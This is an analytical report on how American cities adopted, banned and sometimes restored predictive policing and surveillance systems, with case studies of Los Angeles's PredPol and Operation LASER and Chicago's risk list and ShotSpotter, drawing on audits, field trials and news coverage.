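# What municipal bans and rollbacks of predictive policing reveal about resisting profitable AI

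## What cities bought, why it sold, and who could stop it

Predictive policing is the use of software to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. American police departments began to adopt it around 2010. In the same years they also bought software that matches faces, cameras that read license plates, and microphones that detect gunfire. Private companies supply most of these systems, usually by subscription. Some cities later dropped or banned them, and some of those cities then brought them back. These local governments were trying to give up profitable AI products, so the outcomes bear on whether governments could restrain other kinds of AI.

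### Five kinds of product

Place-based prediction software uses a police department's records of the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast where and when crimes are likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. In Santa Cruz, California, which began a pilot in 2011, the software divided parts of the city into blocks of 500 by 500 feet and identified those where crime was most likely, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. PredPol, one of the best-known vendors, based its forecasts on the observation that a crime in one place raises the risk for nearby properties. Critics worried most about a feedback loop, in which police find more crime wherever the software sends them and the new records then confirm the forecast.

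Person-based prediction ranks individuals using a computer program or a simple points system. Age, suspected gang membership, past accusations and having been the victim of a crime are among the factors that can raise a person's score, and a high score can put them on a list for police attention.

Facial recognition comes in two forms. In a facial recognition search, an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, and software returns the closest matches from a database of known faces. Live facial recognition checks the face of everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist in real time.

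A licence plate reader photographs each passing vehicle and stores its plate and appearance with the time and place. Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, describes a database of these records that police across the country can access. Most of the recent disputes concern the vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta.

Gunshot detection takes more steps. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter system, describes them in its *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The company installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each sensor filters out traffic and wind, and when it picks up a sudden sharp sound, it sends the sound's features, angle and exact arrival time to the company's servers. If at least three sensors picked up the same sound, software works out where it came from. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a bang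 reaches one microphone half a second before another, it began about 170 metres closer to the first. With enough such differences, only one spot on the map fits. A classifier then discards sounds that are plainly not gunfire, an employee reviews the rest, and police receive a location, typically within 45 seconds.

Only the first two products forecast anything. The others give police information about past or current events, and detectives can immediately see their use, such as when a plate reader has recorded a getaway car. A city loses less by dropping a weak forecasting tool than by dropping a tool its detectives use every day.

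### How a product reaches a city

Usually, a police department asks for money, the council approves it and the city signs a contract. The City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract for Phase I* (2026), a council agenda item from the Georgia city, lists a price of $274,458 a year for three years of ShotSpotter over four square miles, or about $68,600 per square mile annually. Savannah invited no competing bids. The police already used the system, and staff argued that changing it would risk interrupting service.

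Much police technology has come by other routes, the largest of which is federal money. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, added up the main grant programmes from 2003 to 2014 and found $9.9 billion for state homeland security, $8.4 billion for high-risk urban areas and nearly $3.8 billion in Justice Assistance Grants, the Justice Department's main fund for local policing. Those totals cover training and equipment of every sort, and few programmes recorded how much went on surveillance. The Justice Assistance programme did, and its records show that 113 state and local governments used its grants to buy licence plate readers in the 2012 programme year. None of the grant rules in Crump's three case studies required a decision by local elected officials. Seattle's council accepted about $3.6 million to train emergency workers, and the police spent some $82,500 of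 it on a surveillance drone that council members learned about from the news.

Federal grants also paid for prediction software, sometimes in very small amounts. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Subscription service for July 1, 2016 through June 30, 2017 for PredPol* (2016) records a grant of $12,805 to keep one city police department in Los Angeles County subscribed for a year. An amount that small is easy to miss in a city's accounts. The privacy group EPIC put the bureau's grants for "smart policing" projects of all kinds at nearly $60 million since 2009. Federal funding also tends to end while the city is still using the system. EFF reported in 2026 that a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock network in Sumner, Washington, after which the city owed roughly $39,000 a year.

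Vendors offer free trials too, and in many places a trial does not trigger the approvals that a purchase would. Police also get software through private donors. In 2007 the Los Angeles police wanted software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Buying it with city money would have meant about a year of public meetings and a council vote. Instead, the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a charity that supports the department, bought the software with $200,000 from the retailer Target and donated it. ProPublica found no record that the council voted on the gift. The president of the city's police commission told ProPublica that asking the foundation for a grant spares the department nearly all of the usual "red tape".

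Once a system is in place, the contract helps keep it there. A Flock order form from the City of Monroe, in Washington state, renews automatically for at least a year at a time unless one side gives notice 30 days before renewal. SoundThinking describes a "land and expand" strategy, and about 39 percent of its ShotSpotter customers have expanded their original coverage area. On SoundThinking's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), managers told investors that police come to build the company's products into daily operations, and that this creates "meaningful switching friction".

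Some purchases never come before an elected body because they fall just below the amount that requires a vote. In Anoka County, Minnesota, the county board must vote on contracts above $175,000. The sheriff first discussed a two-year Flock contract for $245,000 with the board, then signed a one-year contract for $174,500 on his own authority, according to the local news site Sahan Journal (2026). One county commissioner complained that she heard of it only after he had signed, while another had no objection. The sheriff's spokesperson said the smaller contract avoided "legal ambiguity".

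### Why selling was easy

Vendors sell these systems to police departments by promising faster arrivals, more solved cases, and better use of patrol hours. Often the federal government or a donor pays. The systems also burden people who had no part in the purchase, such as a driver whose trips are stored in a database or a teenager whom officers keep visiting because of a score. These people may not know the system exists, and if they don't, they won't complain about it, so their council member hears only from the police. Crump contrasts surveillance, which stays largely invisible, with military equipment, which the public eventually sees in use.

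Critics sometimes draw this division too sharply. SoundThinking cites an analysis of its own data suggesting that about 80 percent of the gunfire its sensors detect goes unreported by residents. If that is right, the sensors may also help the people who live near them by bringing ambulances that would otherwise not have come.

Secrecy can also hurt the police. Crump judged that the hidden purchases in Seattle added to public opposition and may have ended some useful programmes. In Columbia Heights, Minnesota, hundreds of residents came to public meetings about the city's Flock cameras in 2026, and the council then voted unanimously to remove them.

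### Who can stop a deployment

Eight kinds of actor have ended or could end these systems. Their powers differ greatly, and the details vary with state law and city charters.

| Actor | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief or sheriff | Can switch a system off at once | A successor, or the council, can switch it back on |
| Mayor or city manager | Directs city departments; may sign or cancel contracts | Depends on the council for money |
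| City council or county board | Controls the budget, approves larger contracts, passes local law | Cannot vote on a purchase it does not know about |
| Inspector general or auditor | Obtains records and publishes findings | Can usually only recommend |
| Court | Can declare a use unlawful and order it to stop | Acts only when somebody sues |
| State legislature | Can ban or permit a technology across the state and override cities | Slow, and open to lobbying from every side |
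| Voters | Can pass or reject ballot measures and replace officials | Some ballot questions are only advisory |
| Vendor | Can withdraw a product or refuse a customer | Loses revenue by doing so |

An inspector general or auditor can influence a decision without the power to order it. Seattle's auditor found no evidence that cameras in city parks had reduced crime, and the council ordered their removal. An advisory vote can also decide the outcome if officials commit in advance to follow it. In November 2026, residents of League City, Texas, voted by 25,436 to 21,673 against keeping the city's 55 plate readers. The council had already resolved to remove or cover the plate readers within 72 hours of certifying a vote against them. Percival points out that residents voted on whether the system should continue, not on whether it helps to solve cases.

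These actors often oppose each other. In Richmond, California, the police chief turned off the license plate readers in November 2025, and the council voted 4–3 the following March to turn them back on, Richmondside (2026) reported. Denver's council unanimously refused a $666,000 extension for Flock cameras in May 2025, but the mayor's office let them keep running during a review. A vendor can also keep a system running. When police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided to stop paying for ShotSpotter, the company kept supplying it for free.

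The dispute in Troy, New York, escalated furthest. A Flock contract worth about $78,000 a year renewed automatically at the end of March 2026. The council president said the council would tell the city auditor not to pay, because city leaders had not had enough notice of the renewal. The mayor then declared a public safety emergency to keep the cameras (Shrestha, 2026, *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate*). By September the council had voted 7–0 to curb the mayor's emergency powers, the mayor had promised a veto, and the two sides were in court (WAMC, 2026, *Troy City Council limits mayor's emergency powers after Flock dispute*).

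At least one camera program ended without the involvement of anyone listed in the table. In the summer of 2026, thieves took all eight Flock cameras in Winona, Minnesota, and the police decided not to put them back.

### Reversals, pre-emptive bans and three questions

Reversals and pre-emptive bans are different kinds of evidence, though newspapers tend to report both as a city banning AI. In a reversal, someone with authority over a system already in use decides to end it, whereas a pre-emptive ban prohibits technology that the city is not using. A pre-emptive ban takes nothing away from the police, who have no contract to break and no officers who rely on the product, and the vendor loses only a possible sale. A reversal has to overcome an existing contract, officers' reliance on the product and the vendor's interest in keeping a customer. It is therefore stronger evidence of whether a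 public body can give up something that its own staff want and a company profits from. The pre-emptive ban may still be the better policy, because it comes before anybody depends on the system.

A third kind of measure, the surveillance ordinance, requires public notice and a council vote before police acquire or use surveillance technology. The council can still approve the technology.

We can compare the cases by asking three questions about each. The first is whether the police were using the system. A department can hold a licence for software that its officers ignore, and a council can ban a product that the police gave up years before. The second is why the system ended. Officials like to give principled reasons, but records may show that a grant expired or a budget was cut. The third is whether the city later brought the system back or replaced it, since it may cancel one vendor's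 cameras and order another's.

### From 2010 to December 2026

- 2010–2011: Police in Memphis built a forecasting tool with the local university, and Santa Cruz began its pilot.
- 2013: Seattle passed the first surveillance ordinance.
- 2018: The maker of ShotSpotter bought HunchLab, a place-based prediction product, and later renamed it ResourceRouter.
- 2020: Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Almost a dozen cities, San Francisco and Boston among them, had by then banned police use of facial recognition.
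- 2024: San Francisco's voters loosened their city's surveillance ordinance in March. SoundThinking lost its ShotSpotter contract in Chicago.
- February 2026: Mountain View, California, ended its plate reader contract by a unanimous council vote, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).
- July 2026: The Los Angeles police dropped Flock, as Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, reported. Many of the objections across the country concerned federal immigration officers' access to the data.
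- August 2026: Ninety cities and counties ended Flock contracts in a single month, which brought the total since 2021 to 214. The count comes from Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, by way of TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).
- November 2026: Plate readers and other surveillance technology went to the ballot in a couple of communities, and voters rejected them, as Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, describes.

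The 214 cancelled contracts were all with one company, Flock, and places that cancelled may still use plate readers from another. Flock says it works with more than 7,000 law enforcement agencies, so most of its customers have stayed. SoundThinking, which entered the plate reader market in 2024, told its investors that it had already seen "palpable customer dissatisfaction with competitive products".

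## Los Angeles: an audit, a protest campaign and a budget crisis

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) was one of the first police departments to adopt both place-based and person-based prediction. It used PredPol, which university researchers had developed with the department, to predict where crime would occur. Its person-based predictions came from Operation LASER, its own programme, which also had a place-based component. The chief of police ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. Campaigners claim credit for both decisions, but the evidence for that claim is much stronger for LASER.

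### How PredPol ranked places

To calculate how far one crime raises the risk of others nearby, PredPol's founders took a formula that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks and applied it to crime records. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divided the map into boxes 150 metres square and calculated a crime rate for each box:

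λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t. The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. On average, one crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω controls how quickly the boost fades.

In an example with invented numbers, a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or one every hundred days, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. One day after a burglary, the boost is 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, so the total is about 0.028. The box then ranks above one with twice its background rate and no recent crime. After 30 days the boost has shrunk to about 0.001, and the box is nearly back to its background rate.

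To find μ, θ and ω, the software starts from a guess, calculates how likely each past crime was to have followed from an earlier one, adjusts the three numbers to match, and repeats until they settle. It then ranks the boxes and maps the top 20 for officers to patrol when they have no calls to answer.

The map changed slowly. In the LAPD's Southwest Division, 97 percent of the boxes on one day's map appeared again the next day, and 62 percent were there 30 days later. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* describes a complaint from other police departments that PredPol mostly told officers what they already knew. The Southwest figures give that complaint some support.

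### How Operation LASER ranked people

The LAPD designed LASER with a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, and paid for it mainly with two federal grants worth about $900,000. It began in the Newton area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by 2018. Its designers wrote that it would target "with laser-like precision the violent repeat offenders and gang members".

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, gives the best description of how the department's "Chronic Offender" program worked. Analysts in each police area read arrest reports and the cards on which officers record street interviews. They picked out people who seemed to be involved in violence or gun crime and gave each person points. The 12 people with the most points became the area's "Chronic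 Offenders". Officers could then receive a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicles, and commanders could send officers to check on them at home.

The table shows the original points scheme, applied to two imaginary people.

| Factor | Points | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 | 0 | 5 |
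| Any violent crime on record | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **25** | **12** |

Person A has no arrests for violence or involving a gun, yet scores 25 points, twice as many as Person B, who has both. About 59 percent of the people in the programme's database had 25 points or fewer, so 25 was not a low score by its standards. In 2017 the department began giving five points for every violent arrest and every gun incident in the past two years. That raised the scores of people with several recent arrests, but Person A would still have had 25.

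Police contacts made this possible. None of the programme's documents defined a "quality" contact, but staff told the Inspector General it meant an interview card on which an officer had mentioned a gun. Several people had between 20 and 45 contacts on record. The department's guidance suggested that officers who saw a listed person might stop and interview them, so being on the list could lead to more points. The city attorney had approved a warning, for use in the bulletins, that being on the list did not justify a stop. One area's bulletins instead advised officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

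### What the inspector general found

The inspector general, Mark Smith, works for the Board of Police Commissioners, the five-member civilian body that oversees the department. His staff read the programme's documents and visited eight areas. They also analysed a database of 637 people and compared patrol time and crime in 2017 with those in 2018.

The areas had applied the points scheme inconsistently. Five of the eight took names from officers' informal suggestions, and two did not use points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Across the database, 112 people had a score of zero.

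Detailed scores existed for only 255 people. Of these, 44 percent had one violent arrest or none, and about half had no gun-related arrest. The 44 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the Inspector General calculated the number of arrests by dividing points by five, and under the original rules a violent record of any length earned only five points. Still, there were real cases like Person A, since 34 people had no points for violence.

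The effect on the people listed is harder to judge. Nearly 30 percent had no police activity recorded against their names. Officers who tried to check on someone's parole or probation failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. About half of the entries in the database may or may not have been related to LASER. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had asked for the review, objected in MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* that the review ignored the harm to people and communities.

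Whether the active list looks racially skewed depends on what it is compared with. Of the people on it, 53 percent were Latino and 31 percent Black. The Inspector General noted that these shares were close to the two groups' shares of violent crime arrests, 49 and 34 percent. Inverse compared the list with the city's population, which is less than 60 percent Latino and Black combined. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a comparison with arrests will hide that bias.

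LASER also had 40 "zones", which analysts drew around clusters of gun crime. Officers were to spend their spare time on duty there. Vehicle trackers logged 138,498 hours in the zones in 2018, but 51 percent of those hours came from vehicles not in service. The department argued that even an empty police car deters crime. But in three areas, a zone included an LAPD building, so the cars parked there counted as patrols.

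After removing the idle hours from those three areas' zones, the inspector general's staff found that violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them between 2017 and 2018. The zones did better than the surrounding streets in seven areas and the same or worse in six. Because the zones were not chosen at random, a gap of one percentage point is almost no evidence of whether LASER worked.

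Earlier claims of success rested on Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Justice & Security Strategies reported that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other areas. But the firm had helped design the programme and earned about $413,000 from it. The Inspector General knew of no later study in any area.

PredPol's records were no better. The department had two systems for measuring how long officers spent in the boxes, and they gave very different figures. For one area, the first recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901; for another, they recorded 9 and 373. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute. Most of these were probably officers driving past. The Inspector General concluded that it was impossible to tell from the department's data whether either programme had worked.

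### The experiment in PredPol's favour

Unlike most police software, PredPol had been tested in a published field experiment. Mohler and colleagues ran it in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm separately marked boxes on a map for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, so officers did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had made theirs. The experiment produced 510 usable days of data.

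The algorithm predicted where crime would occur better than the analyst did. The fairest test is to count crimes on days when officers were not patrolling the predicted boxes, because patrols may drive crime away. On those days in Southwest Division, 4.7 percent of the targeted crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes and 2.1 percent in the analyst's. Both figures are small because the boxes covered little more than 1 percent of the division.

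The effect on crime is less certain. The researchers compared the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average of about 600 minutes a day, that works out to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division, a 7.4 percent reduction from the roughly 58 expected otherwise. On days with the analysts' maps, the reduction was about half as large and too small to distinguish from chance.

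This method could make patrols look more effective than they were, because officers patrolled the boxes in their spare time and had less of it on days with a lot of crime. That problem affects both kinds of map, so the difference between them should be more reliable. But the difference is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of nearly 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's online register of tested programmes, nevertheless presents the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant improvement over analysts.

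The 2018 study used the same experiment to test whether the algorithm changed who got arrested. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests whichever map officers had. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high with the algorithm's map, but so was crime, and total arrests in each division did not rise. The study compared the algorithm with human analysts who also sent police to hot spots, so it would not detect a bias if both unfairly sent officers to the same groups. It also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

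Both studies had authors with a stake in the results. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol. Five of the 2015 paper's seven authors held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part. Mohler and Brantingham were also directors of PredPol when they wrote the arrest study with Matthew Valasik, a sociologist. They disclosed these interests, and their admission about the 7.4 percent counts in their favour. UCLA graduate students still asked the police commission in April 2019 to disregard the research, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

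Outside tests have had mixed results. The R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, where the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large, unnamed jurisdiction and found that patrols in the predicted boxes reduced serious property crime.

Even if PredPol worked in the experiment, it may not have worked in daily use, because officers appear to have spent much less time in the boxes it marked. During the experiment, officers with the algorithm's map spent about ten hours a day in each division's boxes. The inspector general's figures for 2018 and early 2019 come to only two to four hours, depending on which of two measuring systems is used. The comparison is rough because the experiment and the inspector general measured the time differently.

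### The campaign and the end of LASER

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition opposed both programmes from the start of its campaign and never asked for either to be improved. It wants to abolish the police, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD’s data-driven policing programs*. The coalition collected internal documents through records requests and sued when the city withheld some. In May 2018 it published a critical report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, and asked the inspector general to investigate.

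The coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke against the programmes at a special hearing of the police commission on 24 July 2018. The commission ordered the review on 14 August. That month the department stopped using its list of chronic offenders, but neither the public nor Garcia learned of it until the review came out in March 2019.

The department suspended the list seven months before the inspector general reported, so his findings cannot have caused the suspension. The public hearing is the most likely cause, as the inspector general dates the instruction to suspend the list to just after it. At that stage the department still planned to revise the list and bring it back.

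After the review, the department gave up that plan. The chief, Michel Moore, told the commission on 5 April 2019 that officers would stop using the chronic offender bulletins. On 9 April commissioners questioned him at a meeting that protesters repeatedly disrupted, and the next day he and other leaders ended all of LASER. The department's spokesman said the data were "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). He also said that police leaders had recognised the concerns of commissioners and the public.

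The campaign and the review together best explain the end of LASER. The campaign brought about the hearing and the review, and the review gave commissioners findings that the chief could not easily dismiss. A lack of money is a less likely explanation. The department had spent all but about $400 of the two federal grants by September 2018, but it had planned to extend LASER to the remaining five areas in 2019, so the end of the grants does not seem to have worried it.

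### The end of PredPol

The department kept using PredPol despite the same campaign and review. At the April 2019 meeting, commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not suspend it until somebody had evaluated it. Moore answered that dropping it would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared evaluating the program while still using it to "working on your car as it drives down the highway", Courthouse News reported.

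In October 2019 the LAPD announced that it would set up a unit to oversee its data programmes and publish regular reports, and that officers would no longer record their time in PredPol boxes on their computers. Ending those records removed one of the two measures that had disagreed, but it also left less evidence of whether officers followed the forecasts. The coalition delivered a letter against PredPol from more than 400 academics. The commission cleared the public from the room and voted 3–0 to accept the changes. One commissioner had stepped aside from the vote because her charity had taken $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company hoped to expand within the LAPD.

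Six months later the department dropped the software. In a 15 April 2020 memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore wrote that the city's financial crisis and the pandemic had led to an "immediate freeze of new contractual agreements". He put the cost of PredPol at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hamid Khan, who led the coalition's campaign, rejected this explanation and told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up".

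Moore's account fits the facts better. He had defended PredPol throughout 2019, and the commission had just voted to keep it. He still thought its principles were valid when he announced its end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020). The cost is believable too. The inspector general had noted in 2019 that PredPol was then free to the department, so keeping it in 2020 probably meant signing a paid contract during a freeze. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) agreed with him about the cause, although its writer despised the software.

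Khan's account still has some merit. A budget freeze forces a department to make cuts, but the department chooses what to cut. The LAPD could not show that PredPol reduced crime, and the software drew angry crowds to commission meetings, so it was easy to give up. The campaign may well have made PredPol one of the first things cut. But without the pandemic, the department would probably have kept using it, at least for a while.

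### What the department uses now

When Moore announced the end of PredPol, he said the department's crime analysts had similar tools that could do the job for now, according to TNW's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The day before, the department had posted a handbook for a new programme on its website. *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021) describes how the new programme works.

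Analysts look for places where crime has risen over the past year and label them "Neighborhood Engagement Areas". Officers are to work with residents there on practical remedies, such as better street lighting. They also concentrate patrols on "micro-geographic locations" of one or two street blocks, 500 to 1,000 feet long. A year earlier, Moore had proposed hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, MyNewsLA reported. PredPol's boxes are the same size. The handbook limits the analysis of crime reports to "only" four kinds of data, but a fifth item allows anything else an investigation needs, including information about suspects.

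The new programme also deals with people. If car thefts rise in an area, for example, officers should consider checking on residents who have a conviction for car theft and are on parole or probation. This is a real change from LASER, because a court or the state imposes parole and probation, whereas a person's LASER score could rise when officers kept interviewing them. The handbook has no points scheme and no quota of 12 names.

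The Center for Health Journalism described the new programme as a quick repackaging of the old tools, and Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reported that it shared many of their flaws. These critics are right that it kept the focus on small hot spots and some of the software. LASER had run on a data platform from Palantir, whose software the department received as a gift, and Hackman and colleagues still list Palantir among the analysts' tools, alongside ordinary mapping programs. The LAPD gave up its points scheme and its outside forecasting product, but it continued to use crime data to choose where to patrol.

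By 2026 the argument in Los Angeles had moved to drones and licence plate readers. In February the police commission unanimously accepted a $2.1 million donation to send dozens more drones to emergency calls, although several commissioners worried about the data the drones collect, according to The LA Local's *LAPD approves $2.1 million expansion of drone first responder program* (2026). The city also has hundreds of licence plate readers from Flock. The department let its three-year agreement with Flock expire in July over privacy and control of the data, according to Percy's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*. Many residents thought this meant the cameras would be removed. Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) reports that four days after the announcement, police officials told the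 commission they were negotiating a new contract with the company.

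## Chicago: a risk list that ended with its grant, and a gunshot detector that voters want back

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, ended in 2019, about a month after the federal grant that paid for it ended. No public campaign to restore it followed. In 2024 Mayor Brandon Johnson switched off ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, against the wishes of his police superintendent and most of the city council. In November 2026 about 72 percent of voters asked for gunshot detection back. There was little evidence that either system reduced violence, so something else must explain why Chicagoans want only one of them back.

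### How the Strategic Subject List worked

From 2012, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model for the police department. The first five were called the Strategic Subject List. The sixth, launched in January 2019, was renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model and sorted people into tiers instead of giving them scores. The models estimated how likely a person was to be involved in a shooting within 18 months, as either the shooter or the victim, so an officer could not tell from a high score which role was more likely.

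The fullest account of the programme is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Version 5 of the risk model used the number of times someone had been shot or been the victim of a serious assault, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It also used gang affiliation, age at latest arrest (younger people scored higher), and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

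The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they had any history of violence, so someone arrested for speeding could have a score. By July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. The model was meant partly to find future victims, but it left out many past victims, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested and could not score someone who had been shot but never arrested.

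Police used the scores in a programme called Custom Notifications, which aimed to connect people at risk with social services. But under the department's orders, a person who received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Commanders could also use a score to help choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. The county sheriff also had access, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency did. The department sometimes sent scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office as well.

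### RAND's evaluation of the 2013 pilot

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated the first version of Chicago's risk list in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). In the 2013 pilot, the department gave local commanders a list of the 426 people the model rated at highest risk. The commanders were supposed to intervene before anything happened.

The researchers used each person's record to estimate how likely that person was to be put on the list, then compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar odds. They could not use ordinary Chicagoans for comparison because they were already much less likely to be shot. The researchers also used the city's past homicide trend to estimate how many killings to expect without the pilot, and compared that estimate with the actual number.

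People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The citywide analysis found no effect on homicides either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects when trying to close shooting cases.

The matching may also have been imperfect, leaving the listed people more dangerous to begin with. They would then probably have been shot more often too, which RAND did not find, but with only 426 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference. If officers did use the list to find suspects, it created a feedback loop, because arrests for violence raised a person's score in later versions.

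RAND was testing whether being on the list changed what happened to people, not whether the model predicted well. An accurate forecast does no good if the police have nothing useful to do with it, and RAND's interviews suggested that commanders had little guidance on what to do. Training had not improved much by the time the inspector general looked, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One estimated that 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3 percent as confirmed gang members.

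The programme continued after the evaluation. When RAND published its findings, the department announced that it was already using Version 5, though nobody had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. A department that revises its software faster than researchers can test it can always reply that the criticism is out of date, even without evidence that the new version is better.

### Why the list ended

The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The last grant period, which had already been extended by a year, ended on 30 September 2019. In August the department told the inspector general that it intended to shut the programme down, and it did so on 1 November.

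The inspector general published the advisory on 23 January 2020, almost three months after the shutdown, so its publication cannot have been the cause. The inquiry might have contributed, because investigators were already questioning agencies about the scores by April 2019. Senior officers knew about the inquiry, and the scores had embarrassing faults. The department had not updated any of them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths, and others showed more weapons offences in the past four years than in the past ten.

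The investigators also objected that the score counted arrests without convictions, even when prosecutors had dropped the case or a jury had acquitted the defendant. A score could lead to harsher treatment, they argued, so the department could end up punishing people for something no court had found they did. The inspector general took no position on whether an arrest alone helps to predict violence, though it may well do so.

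Money is still the better explanation for the shutdown. As late as January 2019 the department had no plan for continuing the programme after the grant. By August it still had not obtained the model from the university, so it could not have run the programme on its own. But a lack of money isn't the full explanation, because the department spends well over a billion dollars a year and could have funded a tool it valued. When the grant ended, the department had to decide whether the scores were worth paying for, and apparently nobody there thought they were.

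The advisory could still influence what the department did next. It recommended that the department delete the scores from its databases, cut off outside agencies' access and remove references to the list from its orders. Without these steps, old scores could have stayed in circulation. In August 2019, seven months after the sixth version replaced the list, two orders still named the list. The Custom Notifications programme continued after the shutdown, using other sources of referrals, and could still lead to harsher charges. The department also said it might build another system to predict who would be involved in violence.

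### What ShotSpotter's alerts led to

ShotSpotter operated in Chicago from 2017 to 2024, only in neighbourhoods on the South and West Sides. Its vendor is SoundThinking, which also bought some of PredPol's assets. The system locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. Identifying the source is harder, because software and then an employee must judge whether the sound resembles gunfire without a view of the street, and they can mistake a firework or a backfiring car for a gunshot.

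In August 2021 Chicago's inspector general published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*. The office counted 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021 (about 97 a day). Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The office also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as an extra reason to stop people there or pat them down.

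The company replied that the report did not question its accuracy, which an audit had put at 97 percent using feedback from more than 120 customers. It also argued that a lack of physical evidence does not mean that nobody fired a gun. This second argument is a good one, because a shooter can pick up the casings or fire from a moving car, and officers searching a dark block can miss evidence. The 9.1 percent is therefore a minimum for how often the alerts were right.

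The 97 percent figure has the opposite problem. It depends on customers reporting errors to the company, and officers who arrive to find an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong. Most false alarms would never be reported, so the figure is closer to a maximum. The range between the two figures is huge, and neither shows how many alerts were really gunfire. It is also unclear how much worse the alerts were than 911 calls about gunfire, which can lead officers to an empty street too.

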